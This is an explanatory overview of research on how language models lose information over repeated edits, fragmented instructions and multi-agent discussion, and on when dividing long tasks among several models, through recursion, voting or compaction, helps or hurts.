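Most of the damage came in a few bad steps, although the averages make it look gradual. Pairs of edits in which the document lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. GPT-5.4 got through all 20 edits without such a failure in 45% of its runs. A user who checked the first few edits could therefore find nothing wrong and still end up with a badly damaged document.

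The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. In the parcel example, a weaker model might leave the exception out of the handbook, while one of the strongest might include it with the wrong time, saying that the porter takes refrigerated parcels after 3 p.m., which is harder to notice.

The edits were the same with and without the unneeded documents, so comparing the two conditions is a fair test of overload. Removing the documents raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20, which means a short test would miss most of the harm from extra text. But GPT-5.4 still lost 22% of the content without the unneeded documents, so they explain only a minor part of the problem.

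The size of the document being edited mattered more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in those of about 10,000. The score is a proportion, so a longer document doesn't lower it just by giving the model more chances to make mistakes. But splitting and merging a long ledger may well be harder, because there are more entries to keep in order.

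Models also seem to preserve more when the material is familiar. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved practically everything. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

The test probably overstates the damage in everyday work somewhat, since people seldom ask for an edit and then its exact reverse. Newer models should also do better. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later.

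### The same instruction in pieces

A handover that contains all the necessary information can still fail because the information arrives a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes until he has 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. When the problem is split into pieces, the model first receives only the fact that Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight, and the melting rate comes last. A model that answers just before the last piece will answer three hours, and it has to abandon that answer when it receives the melting rate.

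Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces. When the researchers put the same pieces in a single prompt as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. These are the scores of two models on four of the tasks:

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0% | 86.8% |
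| All pieces in one prompt | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| The same, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

The last row gives the best evidence about the cause. By the end, GPT-4o had the full list in its latest message, as it did when all the pieces came in one prompt, but it scored 14 points lower. The earlier conversation must have lowered the score. That conversation included the model's own wrong answers, and in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, such answers made later mistakes more likely. The true effect may be larger than 14 points, because the scoring gave credit for a correct answer at any stage of the conversation.

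Length is a poor explanation for the drop in performance, because most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, according to the 2026 version of the paper. The models also kept the ability to do the tasks. When the researchers ran each instruction ten times, performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. This could happen if a model's results depended on whether its early guesses happened to be right.

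On the maths and programming tasks, models averaged 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when their first attempt came in the last fifth. The timing was not fixed in advance, so some of that gap may come from differences between the problems. Warning the models that the instruction would probably arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%.

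Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33% in a retest of models from GPT-5 onward, although some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The researchers recommend having the model summarize all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from the summary. That removes the old wrong answers, but the summary is itself a handover, so somebody should check that it includes every detail of the requests.

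### Facts that only one model holds

Sometimes several models each hold part of the information and have to pool it by exchanging messages. Psychologists have long studied this situation in people, using tasks called hidden profiles. Group members share some facts that favor a wrong choice, and each member also knows something the others don't. The right choice becomes clear only when they combine the facts they don't share.

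Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a test called HiddenBench from 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents (models acting as members of a group) choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst option.

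Each agent also has one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should choose North Hill, which also has a driveway. None of the private facts looks decisive alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

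Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with groups of people on three of the tasks:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Human performance is not a high standard here. A 2012 meta-analysis summarized in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spend much more time discussing facts they all know than facts only one member knows.

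Overload is an unlikely cause of the groups' errors, since the evacuation task has only 11 short facts and one agent can usually handle all of them. Li, Naito and Shirado found that the agents could use a private fact once somebody mentioned it. They went wrong by settling on a choice using the shared facts without asking what else the others knew. Larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of its agents did.

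The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only its own share. They also designed the shared facts to point to the wrong answer. In ordinary teamwork, shared facts would often point to the right answer, so a group that ignored its private facts would still do well.

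Simple rules for structuring the discussion substantially improved results in several model families. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same 65 tasks to test a different remedy, which instructs agents to consider what the others might know or lack and to separate their observations from their interpretations. In the evacuation task, for example, the agent that knows about the dam needs another agent to report the observation "the river is just below the bridge" rather than the interpretation "the bridge is still open."

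## Does dividing a long task among several models help?

Dividing a long task among several models helps when its parts are independent and somebody knows how to separate them. On most other tasks, one model given the same amount of computation does about as well or better.

Suppose the forty-page staff handbook is too long for one model to use reliably. Ten models could read four pages each, so each would have a short context with few similar rules to confuse. But if the general rule about parcels is on page 4 and the exception is on page 31, no model reads both. The model that combines their notes will miss the exception unless the model that read page 31 included it.

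Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this cost with an inequality from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The messages that models write from a long context can't contain more information about the correct answer than the context itself. A model that used the whole context perfectly would therefore never do better by reading the messages instead. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so dividing the task can still help if a model loses more accuracy by reading the full context than by relying on the messages.

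### A model that calls itself

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets a model work on a long text without reading it all. To count the complaints among several hundred messages, for example, the system stores the messages as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes a program that splits the text into batches, calls another model to count the complaints in each batch, and adds up the results. Only a shortened version of the program's printed output goes into the first model's context. The first model can then revise the program or store a final answer for the system to return.

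The helpers can be ordinary models (one level of recursion) or divide their own batches further (two or three levels). The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the helper. CodeQA has questions about collections of program code, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires judging nearly every entry in a text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

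| Method | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
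| Recursive system, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window of 272,000 tokens. Some CodeQA inputs were also too long. The inputs for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs did fit, so those two tests are better evidence that dividing a task helps a model use what it can already read. On OOLONG, one level of recursion raised the score by 12 points, or six questions out of 50.

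Much of the improvement came from using code rather than from dividing the task among models. The version with no helpers scored 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and achieved about three-quarters of the one-level system's gain on OOLONG-Pairs. Helpers mattered most on OOLONG, where a program without them has to classify entries by crude rules such as keywords. OpenCode matched or beat the one-level system on the first two tests just by keeping the text in a file.

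Zhang and colleagues describe the costs as comparable to those of other methods. One level of recursion cost slightly less than GPT-5 alone on CodeQA ($0.11 compared with $0.13 per question), but about twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs and three times as much on OOLONG ($0.43 compared with $0.14). The typical run was cheap, but a few in which an answer was hard to find raised the average.

Dividing a task further sometimes lowered the score. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level of recursion and 26.0 with two. The model often made programming errors, and the second level gave it more chances to make them because the helpers also wrote programs.

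A 2026 version of the paper also tests GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of connected smaller ones:

| | Maths | Computer science | Chemistry | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive system | 5.6 | 11.0 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive system with hints on dividing the problem | 32.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

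Without hints, the recursive system did far worse than the plain model in maths and computer science, but with hints it did better in every subject. The helpers were the same in both cases, so the trouble in those two subjects was finding a good way to divide the work. The gains in logic and chess may be due in large part to the programs, which can search through moves and possibilities exactly.

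Training can improve a model's ability to divide a long task. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on the four long-text tests rose by a median of 28%, although the training tasks did not come from those tests.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed by eight or nine disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model.

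The system used a separate call for every move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, then the chance that the right one first gets k votes ahead is:

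p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The effect of a small lead is dramatic:

| Lead required | Error per move if single answers are 99% accurate | Chance of a perfect 20-disk solution | Error per move if single answers are 99.9% accurate | Chance of a perfect 20-disk solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically 0% | 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0% | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
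| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | About 1 in a trillion | Over 99.9% |

The model's usual error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, getting three votes ahead takes barely more than three answers per move on average, because the first three nearly always agree.

Voting costs little only because the steps are tiny. If each call had to write many moves, few answers would be entirely correct, and much of the money would go to useless ones. With 99% accuracy per move and a target of 95% reliability, the paper's formula implies that giving each call 100 moves would roughly double the total cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

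Short contexts probably helped even without the votes. The error rate per move changed little as the researchers added disks. With 99.9% accuracy per move and no voting, a model would solve the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time, whereas most reasoning models writing out a single long solution almost never solved it. This comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed.

Voting can't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers accuracy to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé found steps in Checker Jumping that models got wrong more than half the time. Meyerson and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, with one move needing 18 rounds of voting. They reduced shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Accuracy was only around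 90% for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, and each call needs only the current position and the previous move. Few real tasks can be summarized so briefly and completely. A short summary of a contract's first 30 clauses, for example, would leave out details a lawyer needs when revising the rest. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which tasks are hard to divide this way, and report promising early results from having models find the steps themselves when multiplying large numbers.

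### Keeping one model and shortening its context

A single model can also work with a shorter context if the system removes material during the task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats recursion and compaction as two rules for choosing which part of the accumulated text the model receives at each step.

Compaction replaces a long working history with a summary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it worked fairly well on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few documents and the rest can be discarded. With Qwen3-Coder, though, it cost $8.98 per question and scored 38.0, while one level of recursion cost $0.84 and scored 44.7. On OOLONG, compaction barely changed GPT-5's score or cost. The text already fitted in the window, so it probably needed little summarizing. The GPT-5 results may understate what compaction can do, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano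 wrote the summaries.

*Free()* presents Free()LM, a method that deletes reasoning that is no longer needed and leaves the rest unchanged. After every 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the model pauses and a trained add-on marks passages to remove, such as an abandoned approach or a repeated check. The add-on outputs only the beginning and end of each passage, and an ordinary program deletes everything between them. The model then continues from the shortened reasoning.

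To train the add-on, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest deletions in 1,000 maths traces. They continued each trace eight times with the suggested deletion and eight times without, and kept the suggestion as a training example only if it didn't lower accuracy. These are average scores on six sets of hard problems:

| Model | No deletion | Model chooses deletions without training | Free()LM | Change in response tokens with Free()LM |
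|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 45.8% | 48.1% | −21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% | −12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.2% | 67.5% | 70.5% | −26% |

What is deleted matters a great deal. Two methods that removed tokens based on how much attention they received lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 42.1% and 37.7%. Gemini sometimes deleted a useful step, such as setting up coordinates for a geometry problem, and the model had to write it again.

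The two smaller models may have improved partly because deletion gave them more room to reason. Their context windows were limited to 32,000 tokens, and a trace that reaches the limit can't continue. The largest model, which had 128,000 tokens without deletion and 64,000 with it, gained only 1.3 points. But lack of room wasn't the only problem. Of 31 traces in which Qwen3-8B hit its limit, 26 were already repeating themselves, so more room alone would probably have produced more repetition.

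Qwen3-235B solved none of the problems on which it had reasoned for more than 80,000 tokens, while Free()LM scored about 50% on them according to the paper's abstract and 28% according to its conclusion. There were few such problems, and the researchers selected them by the length of the original, failed attempts. Qwen3-235B might also have solved some of them on a second attempt, so the fair comparison would be with a fresh run of that model. Free()LM took 56% longer per problem but used 45% less memory for the stored context.

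### Anthropic and Cognition

Two companies reached apparently opposite conclusions about multi-agent systems in June 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, which search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the search and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

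That comparison didn't hold computation constant. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

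Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its example was a clone of the game *Flappy Bird* built by two subagents. They couldn't see each other's work, so their parts didn't match. Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving both subagents the full task didn't solve the problem. Each still had to decide alone on details the instructions left open, such as the style of the graphics. Cognition advises sharing full agent traces and remembering that "actions carry implicit decisions" (quoted in Antonelli, 2025, *Context Engineering*).

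The companies disagree less than they seem to, because they were describing different work. If two subagents look up different boards of directors, their findings can't contradict each other, and the lead agent can just join the lists. But subagents writing parts of the same program can easily make incompatible choices.

Cognition revised its position in April 2026. It now uses several agents but lets only one write, while the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions", in the words of ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*. For example, one agent writes code and another reviews it in a fresh context. According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It's hard to say how much the fresh context contributes without figures for a reviewer that also sees the writer's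 history.

### Results across six kinds of work

The most extensive comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models on six benchmarks. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without checking them. The other three kinds had a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both.

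| Task | Change from a single agent, worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could investigate different sources in parallel, and the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a coordinator. In the game, a single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third had necessary work to do.

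The researchers gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of total steps, but this didn't fully equalize the computation they used. By the paper's measure, teams with a coordinator had an overhead of 285%, so some of the improvement in finance may come from extra computation.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In the published version, *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tests. Teams mostly failed to help on those two tests, so always choosing a single agent might also have scored well. The paper sensibly treats the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal one.

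A simple model in *PACE*, a 2026 paper by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, suggests why such a threshold might exist. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. Average accuracy then moves toward 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. Discussion therefore helps a group that starts at 50% accuracy and hurts one that starts at 90%. The real rates, and therefore the threshold, would vary with the models and the task.

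### Comparisons at equal computation

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The questions required several connected facts about the world. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, a series of workers answered them, and another model combined the results. In the debate, two models answered separately and criticized each other before another model decided. The scores are averages over four models and two tests:

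| Reasoning budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams outperformed the single agent only at the smallest budget, which is too little for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, debate came very close to the single agent's average performance but didn't exceed it. When teams failed, they had often explored too widely and drifted from the question, while single agents that failed had often explored too little.

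The researchers also damaged the input to see when dividing the work would become worthwhile. A single Qwen3-30B agent still beat the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the team did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. Such distractors are more realistic than random tokens, so this result is evidence against using a team merely because a prompt contains them. However, these tests were about world knowledge and don't show what would happen with millions of tokens of documents.

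Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that many had compared a team with a single answer from one model. A fairer comparison is with one model that answers several times independently and takes a vote. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over a vote. Across the comparisons with voting or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average.

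In one study, a vote on five agents' opening answers, written before they read each other's, was 74.7% accurate. A debate among the five agents was 71.5% accurate, and single answers were 67.0% accurate. The vote also used far fewer tokens. If a prompt and an answer are equally long, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, because each agent has to read what the other four wrote.

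Discussion can add information only if the agents know different things and share them well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among the agents in a hidden-profile task, their debate did worse than random guessing among the four options. The groups in HiddenBench also shared their private facts poorly.

Another 2026 study, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, concludes that for agents that deal with users, "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". This is a reasonable default for most work, because a single agent is simpler and usually cheaper to run.

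### Tasks worth dividing

Tasks with independent parts are the best candidates for division. A model can find the directors of one company without knowing those of another, and it can judge whether a message is a complaint without reading the other messages. Moves in the Tower of Hanoi depend on one another, but a model can work out each one from only the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy, so very little information has to pass between calls.

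It also helps to check each part before combining it with the rest. Voting did this for the Hanoi moves, and Cognition's reviewer does it for code. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. Those figures come from an indirect analysis of the agents' transcripts, and the teams' overall failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. Even so, the independent teams had the worst results in both the game and web research.

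If the parts of a task share many details, that is a reason to give the whole task to one model. A program, a contract or a long argument contains many small choices that have to agree, and passing all of them to every model brings back the long context that dividing the task was supposed to avoid.

The parcel job contains both kinds of work. A hundred parcels can be handled in a hundred separate calls, with each call given the parcel's label, its arrival time and the complete rule, including the exception. Revising the handbook is better left to one model, because a change to the night porter's hours could affect rules on several other pages.
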